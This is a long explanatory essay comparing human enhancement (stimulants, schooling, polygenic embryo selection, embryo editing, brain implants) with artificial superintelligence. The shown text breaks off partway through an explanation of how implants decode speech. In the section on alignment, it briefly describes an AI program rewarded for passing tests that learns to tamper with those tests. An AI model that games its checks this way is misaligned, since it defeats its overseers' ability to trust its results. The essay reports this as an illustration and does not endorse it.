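# Human Enhancement or Artificial Superintelligence: Two Routes Past the Limits of Human Thought and Organisation

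## What are the two routes, and what limits are they meant to overcome?

Human enhancement and artificial superintelligence are two proposed ways past the limits of the human mind. Enhancement would change people themselves, for instance with drugs, altered genes or devices in the brain. The other route would leave people much as they are and build machines that outthink them. Both are meant to overcome the same limits. People can hold only a few things in mind at once, their brains are slow compared with electronics and can't grow larger than the skull allows, and most of what they learn is lost when they die.

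### Limits of minds and of organisations

Working memory holds what a person keeps in mind while reasoning. George Miller estimated that it holds seven items, give or take two, and Nelson Cowan later lowered the figure to about four, as *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* recounts. Without rehearsal, an item fades within 15 to 20 seconds. An item is a "chunk", anything the mind handles as one unit, so a familiar pair of words counts as one item instead of two. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes an experiment in which Chen and Cowan stopped people from rehearsing silently and found that they recalled about three chunks, regardless of the length of the list or the size of the chunks. Practice can increase how much each chunk contains, but it does not seem to increase the number of chunks a person can hold.

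Neurons are slow too. *Firing Frequency Maxima of Fast-Spiking Neurons in Human, Monkey, and Mouse Neocortex* reports that a fast-firing type of cell in slices of human brain tissue reached a maximum average rate of 338 signals a second and a maximum instantaneous rate of 453. Most neurons in the cortex fire far less often. A computer processor runs through billions of cycles a second, but this comparison overstates its advantage, because each cycle does very little and a brain has some 86 billion neurons working in parallel. Whole people are slower than their neurons. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) cites an estimate that people process about 10 bits of useful information a second in typing, perception and memory tasks alike.

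An adult brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms, and the skull leaves no room to double its size, whereas a computer's owner can add more hardware. A brain also cannot copy the knowledge it holds. A surgeon who starts school at five and retires at sixty-five has spent six decades learning, and whatever the surgeon has not taught or written down is lost at death.

People get around these limits by working together, but organisations have limits of their own. They lose knowledge when members leave, spend much of their effort on coordination, and are slow. Katja Grace, a researcher who ran an online reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives an example in *Superintelligence 5* (2014). If someone steals chewing gum from the retail chain Target, an employee can react at once, but the company planned its response to theft, including the employee's post and instructions,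 months or years earlier. Organisations have still improved, which Grace credits in *SRG 4* (2014), another of her summaries, to inventions such as writing, printing, currency and better forms of government.

### The basic terms

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to exceed human biological limits. Cognitive enhancement concerns only mental abilities, but includes any intervention, technological or not, that raises them above what they would otherwise have been. Examples are coffee and, where diets lack iodine, iodised salt. Strong amplification is enhancement large enough to produce people with abilities well beyond the present human range.

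Researchers usually measure such gains in IQ points. An IQ test ranks a person against others of the same age. Its makers set the average score at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, at 15. If scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people fall between 85 and 115, about 2% score above 130, and roughly one person in 740 scores above 145. Because IQ is a ranking, a score of 150 does not mean 50% more intelligence than a score of 100. The same curve implies that about eight living people would score above 190, which is six standard deviations above the average. Scores beyond that are extrapolations, because there is hardly anybody left to rank against.

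Average scores on this scale rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century without any exotic technology. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect and still dispute its causes. Strong amplification would be a much larger change. According to Grace's summary, Bostrom thought genetic technologies might produce a population whose average member was smarter than anyone who has ever lived.

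Even that might not amount to superintelligence. An artificial superintelligence ("superintelligence" for short) is an artificial system that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains. One member of Grace's reading group pointed out that "all" is a high standard. A person three standard deviations above the mathematician John von Neumann could perhaps master any one field better than anyone alive, but would lack the time and memory to master every field.

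Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but so much faster that the outside world seems almost still to it. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds, and becomes more capable by adding members or organising them better. It suits work that people can split into parts, and helps less with work that is hard to split. Grace gives the example of searching the internet for a single fact. Someone working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side would finish only a little sooner than one.

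A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice at any speed, much as humans do things that other animals cannot. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) had already made a similar distinction in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He doubted that a thousand years of a dog's life, with its mind running at enormous speed, would add up to one human insight. Bostrom nonetheless expected that each kind of superintelligence could eventually build the others, so they differ in what they can do directly but could eventually achieve the same things. A collective superintelligence need not involve machines, since a large enough and well enough organised society of people might qualify. This is one reason the two routes are harder to separate than they look.

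Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers, or humanity, want it to pursue. These aims can differ, since a system could do what its makers want and harm everyone else. A system can also pursue something that neither its makers nor humanity want. For example, a program that its developers reward for passing tests may learn to tamper with the tests, and a more capable program would be better at tampering.

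### From Huxley to Bostrom

Proposals to improve the human mind are older than computers. Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) finds them in the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane, who predicted in 1923 that societies would use genetics to make people taller, healthier and smarter, and in J. D. Bernal, who speculated about bionic implants in 1929. The biologist Julian Huxley supplied the name. In Huxley's *Transhumanism*, an essay of 1957, the word stands for "man remaining man, but transcending himself". (Bostrom dates this passage to a book of 1927, but it is the 1957 essay that contains it.)

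Huxley proposed mild methods: better education, handsomer towns, limits on population growth and training in spiritual experience. His essay mentions neither implants nor thinking machines. Yet he thought the species would reach an existence as different from ours as ours is from that of "Pekin man", the early human whose fossils came from a cave near Beijing. A change that large raises the question of how far man would still be man.

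Another tradition sought to improve people's tools without changing human nature. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart borrowed the phrase "intelligence amplifier" from the British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby. He had at first rejected it because he didn't intend to raise anyone's native intelligence. He wanted to improve the whole system of a trained person and their language, methods and equipment. To show how much depends on the equipment, Engelbart and his colleagues tied a pencil to a brick and tried to write with it. They wrote more slowly and less precisely, and their writing got larger when they hurried. He argued that if every pencil had been that heavy, record keeping would have developed differently, and so would commerce and government. He also described an imaginary writing machine that could copy passages from old drafts into new ones,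 and expected that even this small convenience would change how people composed their thoughts.

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good wrote that human survival depended on building such a machine early (quoted on organism.earth). He also wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, but only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge quotes this condition, while Bostrom's 2005 history ends the quotation just before it. The research field of alignment grew up around the problem the condition raises.

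A member of Grace's reading group rewrote Good's argument with "person" in place of "machine", so that an ultraintelligent person could improve people and thus produce still better people. Other members accepted the substitution, with reservations. One doubted that greater intelligence alone would be enough, since an ultraintelligent wasp might outthink every other wasp and still be unable to build a simple computer.

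Vinge was the first of these writers to compare the two routes, which he called artificial intelligence and intelligence amplification. By amplification he meant chiefly computer networks and closer links between people and computers. He thought amplification was probably much easier, because in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved". He had hoped it would also be safer, but could not conclude that it was. Amplifying individuals might create a sinister elite, and because millions of years of evolution have made humans deadly competitors, a mind built from scratch might be more benign. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived by either route before 2005 or after 2030.

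Bostrom's *Superintelligence* expanded Vinge's two paths to five. The policy researcher Miles Brundage (2015) judged the book clearer and more rigorous than earlier writing on the subject.

| Path | What would become more intelligent | Bostrom's assessment in 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Software | The way there is unclear, and progress may come in jumps |
| Whole brain emulation | A computer model of a particular brain | Likely to succeed after enough gradual progress |
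| Biological cognition | People, through nutrition, drugs or genetics | Likely to succeed, but perhaps yielding only a weak form of superintelligence |
| Brain–computer interfaces | A person joined to a computer | Unlikely to produce superintelligence |
| Networks and organisations | Groups of people, with their machines | Already improving gradually |

Progress on one path can also speed up progress on another. *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence* has arrows from biological enhancement and better organisations to AI and emulation, because cleverer people in better institutions would make faster progress on both. Bostrom concluded that most of the paths probably end in machine superintelligence, whichever comes first.

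### Why "versus" is only half right

Many of the people who did most to spread the idea of superintelligence were transhumanists. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected people to merge with their machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky was a young transhumanist around the turn of the century and wanted superintelligence to arrive quickly. He is now among the best-known opponents of building it. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, but he expected machines to surpass even enhanced humans in raw ability. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (The Conversation, 2014), he wrote that the limits of machine hardware lie far beyond those of a biological brain, however much anyone enhances it.

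In the same article, Bostrom called enhancing human cognition first perhaps the most attractive path. Enhancement would bring the machines sooner, because smarter humans would do better computer science, and it would not let people keep up with them. Bostrom accepted this for the sake of having "a more competent breed of human" in charge of the transition. His position depends heavily on the assumption that enhancement will improve people's ability to oversee machines more than it speeds up their work in building them.

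Many critics reject both routes. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres treat transhumanism and the pursuit of superintelligence as ideologies with common roots. Opponents of enhancement have long pointed to *Brave New World* (1932), by Julian Huxley's brother Aldous, in which the state breeds citizens for their castes and drugs them into contentment. Bostrom answers that the novel's rulers use technology to stunt people and never to raise their capacities. This is true of the plot but does not address the worry about who would control the technology.

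A person may also want enhancement but oppose superintelligence, as Yudkowsky now does, or want both and care mainly about which comes first. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what must be preserved through the change.

### Four senses of human continuity

Supporters of either route often promise that something human will carry on, and they may mean that the same persons will. If a treatment halted ageing and a woman of forty lived to be four hundred, she would have continued, whatever became of the species. But Vinge thought an immortal mind would have to grow, because one that never changed would eventually resemble a tape loop. He wondered what fellow-feeling such a mind, once it had grown great, could have with "the soul that it was originally".

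Or they may mean the biological lineage. If parents edit the genes of their embryos, and those children later do the same for their own, the family line continues even if the great-grandchildren are posthumans, beings whose capacities lie far outside the human range. No one alive at the start has to survive for this to happen. Vinge's best hope for the future, that humans would become "their own successors", could come true this way.

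Culture and values could continue without either the persons or the lineage. Machines with no human ancestors might still read Homer and keep promises after the last human had died. The lineage could also continue without its original values, if descendants slowly came to hold values that their ancestors would not have endorsed. Philosophers call this value drift.

The fourth sense is human control of the future, which people can lose while keeping everything else. Vinge's kindest scenario for those who chose to stay unaltered was benign treatment, perhaps with "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves". They would be alive and well, with their own children and libraries, but someone else would decide where civilisation goes next.

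## How far can drugs, embryo selection and gene editing raise intelligence?

Adults who want to think better can take stimulants, practise brain-training games, pass a weak current through their scalp or spend more years in education. Of these, only education clearly raises intelligence test scores, and most of the evidence for it comes from young people. Genetic methods may eventually do much more, but most of them work on embryos, so parents would choose them for their children.

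### What works after birth

Researchers usually report effects on intelligence in standard deviations, each equal to 15 IQ points. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts et al., 2020) pooled trials of three stimulants. Methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, improved scores on cognitive tests by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and modafinil, a treatment for narcolepsy, by 0.12. Dextroamphetamine had no reliable effect. An effect of 0.21 would equal about three IQ points, but this conversion overstates the drugs' effect on intelligence, because the trials measured skills such as attention and recall in the hours after a dose, not general intelligence.

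Results are less encouraging on harder tasks. In *Not so smart?*, Bowen and colleagues (2023) gave 40 healthy adults either a stimulant or a placebo and asked them to pick the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. On the drugs, people spent longer and tried more combinations but made worse choices.

People who train their working memory get better at the training tasks and similar ones. Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016) pooled 145 comparisons in *Working Memory Training Does Not Improve Performance on Measures of Intelligence* and found no convincing gain in reasoning, reading or arithmetic when the comparison group also had an activity to do.

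The evidence on electrical brain stimulation is mixed. Horvath, Forte and Carter (2015) found no reliable effect on healthy people's thinking from a single session of direct current. Grover and colleagues (2023) reviewed 102 studies of alternating current, some of them in patients, and found modest improvements on particular tasks. Neither review gives much reason to expect a lasting rise in general intelligence.

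Schooling has better support. Its effect is hard to study because children who do well on tests also tend to stay in school longer. In *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) addressed this problem with three kinds of comparison, using data on more than 600,000 people. Among people with the same earlier test scores, each extra year of education was associated with about one more IQ point. Laws that made pupils stay in school longer raised scores by about two points per extra year. Children who were just old enough to start school scored about five points higher than those who narrowly missed the age cutoff and so had one year less schooling. It remains unclear whether each further year would add as much, and how much of the gain is in general ability rather than the specific skills used in tests.

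### Algernon's law

Evolutionary theory gives a reason to expect little from simple methods. Transhumanists call it Algernon's law, after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, which becomes brilliant after an operation and then declines. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who advocates strong amplification of intelligence and has surveyed the methods, says roughly that if evolution could have made some change to the human brain and did not, the change must be neutral or harmful to reproductive success. Suppose a pill made people cleverer simply by raising the level of one brain chemical. A mutation could have done the same long ago, so if cleverness helped our ancestors leave descendants, the pill probably has a drawback its makers haven't noticed.

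Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg turned this argument into a test in *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009). Anyone who proposes an enhancement should be able to explain why humans have not already evolved it, and they accept three kinds of explanation. First, conditions may have changed. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, which was a serious drawback when food was scarce but matters little in a rich country. Second, people may want things that evolution did not favour. A mathematician, for example, might accept a lower chance of having children in exchange for better proofs. Third, evolution may have been unable to make the change, because it works by small steps and cannot pass through a long series of worse designs to reach a better one.

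Genetic methods have another way round the law. Thousands of variants affect intelligence, most of them so slightly that natural selection is slow to remove the worse versions, and new mutations keep arising. Some people carry more of the better versions by luck, but nobody carries nearly all of them. Combining variants that already exist in healthy people therefore gives less reason to suspect hidden harm than using a drug that pushes one part of the brain beyond its normal range. Some risk remains, since some variants may persist because they help with one trait and harm another.

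### How embryo selection works

A polygenic score predicts a trait, such as IQ, by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. To build one, researchers test many people and read their DNA at the places where people commonly differ. They estimate how much higher or lower people score when they carry each variant, and use these estimates as weights.

Embryo selection requires in vitro fertilisation (IVF). A clinic stimulates the woman's ovaries, collects eggs and fertilises them. After five or six days, an embryologist takes a few cells from each embryo so that a laboratory can read their DNA. *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk* explains that, until recently, clinics could look only for single-gene disorders and large abnormalities such as missing chromosomes. Cheaper genome-wide testing now lets them also calculate a polygenic score for each embryo. The clinic transfers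 the embryo that the parents prefer and freezes the others. If no pregnancy follows, it transfers the parents' next choice.

A short formula gives the average benefit:

**expected gain = expected best of *n* draws × standard deviation of predicted IQ among siblings**

The first term depends only on the number of embryos. For example, the highest of ten values drawn at random from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The second term is 15 × √(R²/2), where R² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score explains. R² is divided by two because embryos from one couple are siblings, and if people choose partners at random, one couple's children show only half of the population's genetic variation.

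Carl Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated the maximum gain from such selection. They assumed in effect that additive genetic effects, those that sum, account for half of the variation in IQ. Half of this genetic variation occurs among siblings, so perfect knowledge of these effects would give a standard deviation of 15 × √0.25, or 7.5 points, among sibling embryos. The best of ten embryos would on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, a gain of about 11.5 points. A genetic score that explains 12% of the variation in IQ would reduce the standard deviation to 3.7 points and the gain to about 5.7.

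| Embryos | Expected best, in standard deviations | Gain if the score explains 12% | Gain if it explains 19% | Gain with perfect knowledge of additive effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 4.3 | 5.4 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 11.5 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 6.9 | 8.6 | 14.0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 9.2 | 11.6 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 11.9 | 15.0 | 24.3 |

Adding more embryos soon stops helping much. With a genetic score that explains 12% of the variance in intelligence, going from 10 embryos to 100 adds 3.5 IQ points. Better knowledge of the genetics of intelligence could double the gain from selection with the same number of eggs.

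The gain also depends on how parents use the ranking. Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues (2021), in *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy*, found that rejecting only the embryos with very high disease risk reduces risk only slightly, whereas choosing the lowest-risk embryo can reduce it a lot. The same holds for IQ. With a score that explains 19% of the variance in IQ, a couple who discarded the lowest-ranked of ten embryos and chose at random from the rest would gain less than one point.

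### Why the real gain is smaller

A score usually predicts differences in intelligence less well between siblings than between strangers, but these figures assume it predicts both equally well. Parents who carry variants associated with high scores also tend to provide more books, more money and better schools, so in a study of unrelated people, some of the apparent effect of the genes comes from these advantages. Siblings also differ in their genes, but they grow up with much more similar advantages. In data on 178,086 siblings from 19 cohorts, the estimated effects of variants on cognitive ability were smaller within families than across the population.

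How much smaller is disputed. Herasight, a company that sells embryo scores, found that its score was 88% as strong between siblings. At that ratio, the gain of 5.7 points from a 12% score falls to 5.0. If the score were only half as strong, the gain would be 2.8. Sibling comparisons remove many biases but not all of them, and they usually require larger samples than ordinary studies, according to The Infinitesimal's *What are we learning from the genes of siblings?*

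Embryo losses during IVF reduce the gain more. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, Gwern's analysis based mainly on data from 2016 and 2017, puts the typical number of embryos at about five. Some have abnormal chromosomes, some do not survive freezing, and others fail to implant or end in miscarriage. The embryo that becomes a child is therefore often not the one the parents ranked first. With the best score of 2016, the expected gain from choosing among ten embryos was about 3 points. When Gwern modelled two real groups of IVF patients, including all these losses, the gain fell to 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other. If losses reduced the gain by the same proportion today, an expected seven points would fall to between one and two. A young couple who paid for several rounds of egg collection could expect to keep more of the gain.

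In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), the geneticists Ehud Karavani, Shai Carmi and their colleagues estimated a similarly modest average gain of about 2.5 IQ points with the genetic scores then available. They also tested scores for height, which is easier to predict than intelligence, in 28 large families with grown children. In most of the families, the child with the highest score was not the tallest.

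Alex Young, a statistical geneticist who now works with Herasight, called the papers of 2018 and 2019 too pessimistic in a podcast interview, Manifold's *Embryo Selection and Frontier Genomics with Dr. Alex Young*. He argued that larger datasets were bound to produce better scores, and scores did improve. But Karavani and colleagues had already said that the gain would grow with the accuracy of the score, so the two sides disagree more about which year's scores to use than about the mathematics.

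### What the companies sell

Herasight and its rival Nucleus Genomics both offer IQ predictions for embryos. Herasight built its score mainly from UK Biobank, a health database of about half a million British volunteers, and kept siblings out of the training data. It then tested the score on 4,642 pairs of these siblings, who had taken a 13-question reasoning test. Across the population, the score correlated with the test results at 0.41, explaining about 16% of the variation. Between siblings, the correlation was 0.36.

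The thirteen-question quiz measures intelligence only roughly, and people who take it twice often get different results. Herasight corrected for this error, which raised the figure between siblings to 0.46. The correction is reasonable, since parents care about a child's ability rather than luck on a short quiz, but it accounts for a good part of the advertised benefit. With the correction, the selection formula gives 5.6 points for five embryos, 7.4 for ten (5.8 without it) and 9.0 for twenty. The corrected results fit the 6 to 9 points that, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, Herasight claimed at its launch. Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, quotes a Herasight scientist who gave only the upper end, "up to 9 points".

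The company also tested the score on 736 pairs of American siblings aged nine and ten, using a much longer set of tests, and obtained a similar result. But outsiders can't check the score itself because Herasight keeps secret how it was built. One of the study's three reviewers recommended rejection for this reason. The editors published the study but acknowledged that nobody could independently verify the reported accuracy. A second score, built by the researchers from public data, supported the general finding that such scores work within families.

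The benefit also depends on ancestry. *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening* explains that scores predict best in populations like the one that supplied the data. In Herasight's American sample, the score was about two thirds as strong in African American children as in those of European ancestry. It was about 59% as strong in East Asian American children, though the sample included only 136 of them.

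Nucleus founder Kian Sadeghi made a bolder claim on X, according to InfoVaticana's *Nucleus, la empresa de embriones respaldada por el fondo de Thiel* (2026). He said the company's new intelligence model could improve an embryo's DNA by up to 14 IQ points. The company says it trained its models on data from more than a million people. The models analyse about seven million variants in each embryo but do not change them.

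Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026) describes a Nucleus technical document of September 2026, which estimates a gap of 14.3 IQ points between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of ten embryos, and 10.8 points among five. Parents who skip the test would, on average, get an embryo in the middle of that range, so the document puts the advantage of choosing the highest-scoring of ten at about 7.2 points.

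Nucleus's model explains about 19% of the variation in its tests. With this share, the selection formula gives a gap of 14.2 points and a gain of 7.1, which nearly match the company's figures. The calculation is therefore sound on its own assumptions, but the announcement emphasised the gap when it should have emphasised the gain. Herasight accuses Nucleus of misleading and unreliable predictions, yet the two companies promise nearly the same benefit from ten embryos. Komando (2026), in *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ*, mentions an outside analysis that put the real advantage closer to 5 points. A couple with five embryos would gain about that much by Nucleus's own estimate.

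According to InfoVaticana, the computational biologist Lior Pachter argued that Nucleus's figures assume people choose their partners without regard to intelligence, which they do not. When clever people marry each other, more of the genetic variation lies between families and less among the children of one couple. This probably reduces the gain only modestly. If partners' scores correlated at 0.2, for example, the gain from selecting among ten embryos would fall from 7.1 points to 6.4.

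A more serious problem for parents is that an average gain is a poor guide to how one child will turn out. The standard deviation of IQ among siblings is typically about 11 points, and a 19% score captures less than a fifth of that variation. Given two embryos, the score would identify the one with the higher eventual IQ about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Even the top-ranked of ten embryos would have roughly a one in four chance of an IQ below the average for that couple's children.

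The National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body of the American advertising industry, objected on similar grounds. In September 2026 it recommended that Nucleus change or withdraw several claims, because the company's evidence did not show that it could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest IQ as an adult. Nucleus said it would appeal, according to The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026).

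The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that clinics should not yet offer polygenic screening, even for disease. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics has warned that the screening is being used before the evidence supports it. The psychologist Eric Turkheimer, a longstanding critic of strong genetic claims about behaviour, also rejects the industry's vocabulary in his essay *The New Eugenics Companies*.

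No company has yet been able to compare its predictions with the adult IQs of children it helped to select, since the first baby chosen with several polygenic scores was, by Gwern's account, born in mid-2020. The services are already on sale. *Optimized Offspring* (D'Agostino, 2026) reports that Orchid, another screening company, charges $2,500 an embryo, and that Nucleus charges about $40,000 for a package that includes IVF. A sample report on Nucleus's website lists "IQ: +2 points" alongside a child's likely height and eye colour.

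### Could genetic methods produce strong amplification?

Even seven points would be less than half a standard deviation. Benson-Tilsen wants to create many people seven standard deviations above average, a level that would occur by chance about once in a trillion births. That would require much more powerful selection, or direct changes to DNA.

One proposal is to make eggs from stem cells, so that a couple could choose among hundreds of embryos. The formula gives a gain of about 14 IQ points for the best of 500 embryos, using a polygenic score that explains 19% of the variance in intelligence. Gwern thinks selection on this scale could add 15 to 30 points in practice. He notes that losing some embryos during IVF would matter little, because the second-best and third-best of 500 are almost as good as the best.

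Iterated embryo selection would go further by repeating the process. Scientists would choose the best embryos, turn stem cells from them into eggs and sperm, and combine these to make new embryos. Each round starts from a higher average, and mixing the genes creates new differences to select from. Many generations of breeding could take place in a laboratory before anyone was born. *Iterated embryo selection* credits Shulman with describing the idea in its present form in 2009. Shulman and Bostrom later estimated that five rounds, each taking the best of ten embryos, could add up to 65 IQ points, and ten rounds up to 130. They expected the true figures to be lower, since each round uses up some of the useful variation. The final embryos might bear little resemblance to any of the original donors.

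Benson-Tilsen favours related methods that select chromosomes or edit stem cells, and estimates their potential with a simple calculation. Existing genetic scores explain more than 12% of the variation in IQ, so their correlation with IQ is at least about one third. If scientists could build a genome whose score was ten standard deviations above the average, the predicted gain in IQ would be a third of that, or about 3.3 standard deviations, which is some 50 IQ points.

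The correlation in this calculation comes from the whole population, but only the effect of the genes themselves matters for an altered genome. If the score is 88% as strong within families, the gain falls from 50 points to 44, and if it is half as strong, the gain falls to 25. A better score would increase the gain, and with Herasight's corrected figure of 0.46, the same ten standard deviations would yield 68 points. None of these gains would bring a child close to seven standard deviations (105 points) above average unless the parents were already far above it.

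The calculation also assumes that genetic effects keep adding up linearly. Roughly one person in 2,300 has an IQ of 150, but the genome in this calculation would be unprecedented. A genetic score ten standard deviations above the average would occur naturally about once in 10²³ births, so no data exist on what such a genome does. Linear addition must fail at some point. If 10,000 equally common variants of equal effect accounted for 35% of the variation in IQ, adding their effects would give a person with all the better versions a meaningless IQ of more than 1,300.

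Farm animals suggest that selection can take a trait far beyond its old range. Zuidhof and colleagues (2014) raised chickens from breeding lines of 1957 and 2005 on the same feed. At eight weeks the older type weighed 0.9 kilograms on average and the newer type 4.2. But selection also damaged the animals. Fast-growing chickens are prone to lameness and heart failure, and breeders must limit the parent birds' food to keep them healthy.

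It is hard to tell from present data whether selecting for intelligence would do similar damage. Earlier genetic studies had linked some of the variants associated with higher intelligence to autism and anorexia. Herasight checked its score against 20 psychological traits in American children and found mostly favourable associations, including fewer symptoms of attention deficit disorder and no significant increase in autistic traits. But these children were nine or ten, too young for most cases of anorexia or schizophrenia to have appeared. All such checks also involve people within the ordinary range, so they could not detect a harm that begins at six standard deviations.

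Benson-Tilsen considers the main bottleneck to be reproducing the chemical marks on the DNA of eggs and sperm. These marks help determine which genes a cell uses. For some genes, the embryo must use only the mother's copy or only the father's, and errors can cause serious disorders such as Prader–Willi syndrome. Cells grown in a dish tend to lose the right marks or acquire wrong ones, so a laboratory might assemble an excellent genome in a cell that could not develop into a healthy baby. The step is possible in mice but has been inefficient. In 2023, Katsuhiko Hayashi's group in Japan made eggs from the cells of male mice, and seven of 630 embryos became pups. The problem remains unsolved in humans, and any child born this way would still need about twenty years to grow up.

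Editing the genes of adults would avoid both problems. Benson-Tilsen puts the maximum gain at two or three standard deviations, and calls even that optimistic. The editing machinery would have to reach a large share of the brain's billions of cells without damaging their DNA. Many of the relevant genes act during childhood, and adults are past the periods when the brain learns most readily.

### Editing embryos

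Editing an embryo changes germline DNA, which the child will pass on. It could add variants that neither parent carries, but intelligence is hard to edit for. A polygenic score often relies on variants that merely sit near the ones that affect the brain, and changing these markers would do nothing. The effects are also tiny: in the example of 10,000 equal variants, replacing one copy adds about an eighth of a point, so a gain of 50 points would take some 400 correct edits. Real variants differ in their effects, so editing the strongest first would reduce the number, if scientists knew which they were.

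In 2026, Dieter Egli's team at Columbia University used base editing to alter human zygotes, which are single-cell embryos, at two places in the genome. Base editing chemically changes one letter of DNA into another without cutting through both strands. The older method, CRISPR-Cas9, cuts both strands, and embryos repair such cuts badly. Egli's laboratory had found in 2020 that a cut could cause an embryo to lose a whole chromosome. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* that the team's purpose was to show that base editing could work without that kind of damage, not to develop a treatment. D'Agostino reports far less chromosome damage than in the earlier experiments.

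Egli says that the technique isn't ready for use in reproduction, and the team did not start any pregnancies. Alexis Komor, a pioneer of genome editing, nonetheless called the work a "gateway to embryo editing to do enhancements". The research is already linked to enhancement through Nucleus, which supports it and whose chief clinical officer co-wrote the paper. But two sites are far fewer than 400, and Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight, whose company profits from selection, says in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* that editing many sites at once "may be quite a few years away".

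Companies that want to edit embryos are starting with disease. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) describes Origin Genomics, a New York company that is testing ways to repair disease-causing genes and hopes to show that the benefits outweigh the risks. A single faulty gene is a much easier target than intelligence because scientists know which DNA letter to change, and one correct edit may be enough.

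The law treats selection and editing very differently. In the United States, parents may select embryos for any trait, and there is no agreed standard for how accurate a prediction must be before a company can sell it (Live Science, 2026). Britain allows clinics to test embryos only for approved serious conditions. Some patients there have got round the rule by requesting their embryos' raw genetic data and sending it to an American company.

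Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo is illegal in most countries that have a policy on it. Françoise Baylis and colleagues (2020) found that 75 of 96 such countries prohibited it and none expressly allowed it. China sentenced the scientist He Jiankui to three years in prison after he announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, and later added a ban to its criminal law. The United States has no criminal ban, but since 2015 Congress has used its annual spending bills to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that would create a pregnancy from an edited embryo. Privately funded laboratory work like Egli's remains legal in much of the country.

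## Can brain implants let people keep pace with AI?

Most genetic methods would enhance people who have not been born yet, but brain–computer interfaces could work on adults. These devices read signals from the brain, write signals to it, or both. Paralysed people already use implants to talk and control computers. Some technologists hope better implants will let healthy people keep up with AI by merging with it, but nobody has shown that an implant makes a healthy person think better.

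### The argument for merging

Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, has summed up its mission as "If you can't beat em, join em". He expects AI to outthink people whatever they do. He thinks phones and computers have already made people something like cyborgs, but the connection is slow because people can pass thoughts to a machine only by typing or talking. At a Neuralink presentation in 2019, he said that even a benign AI would leave people behind, and that a fast enough link to the brain would let them "go along for the ride". Erler and Müller (2025), in *The use and abuse of artificial intelligence (AI) for human enhancement*, observe that why Musk thinks people must merge with AI is much clearer than how they would do it.

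In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued that if two species both want to dominate the planet and only one can, they will come into conflict, so people and AI should form one team. He thought this was probably the best outcome available. He was vague about what merging meant, saying it could involve electrodes in the brain or everyone becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". Befriending a chatbot would do little to settle a struggle for dominance. Electrodes would settle it only if no powerful AI stayed outside the merger, and a company that could build an AI to join with people could also build one that worked without them.

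In *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, Torres (2026) contrasts the essay with Altman's May 2026 statement that OpenAI wants to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them. Altman has also said he would love to upload his brain to a computer, and Torres thinks uploaded minds would be a new species.

### How an implant reads the brain

Noland Arbaugh, paralysed from the neck down after an accident, received Neuralink's first human implant in January 2024. According to *The Merge*, Ashlee Vance's profile of Arbaugh for LIFE magazine, a surgeon removed a disc of skull and a robot sewed very fine threads into the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. The threads carry 1,024 electrodes, which pick up brief changes in voltage when nearby neurons fire. The implant sends the pattern of these changes wirelessly to a computer.

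Software then has to work out what the pattern means. During calibration, the user tries to make certain movements or say certain sentences, and the software learns which patterns go with which attempts. To move a cursor, it converts brain activity into a speed and direction many times a second. To decode speech, it estimates which sounds the user is trying to make and combines this estimate with a language model's knowledge of which words usually go together. In simplified form:

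**P(sentence | signals) ∝ P(signals | sentence) × P(sentence)**

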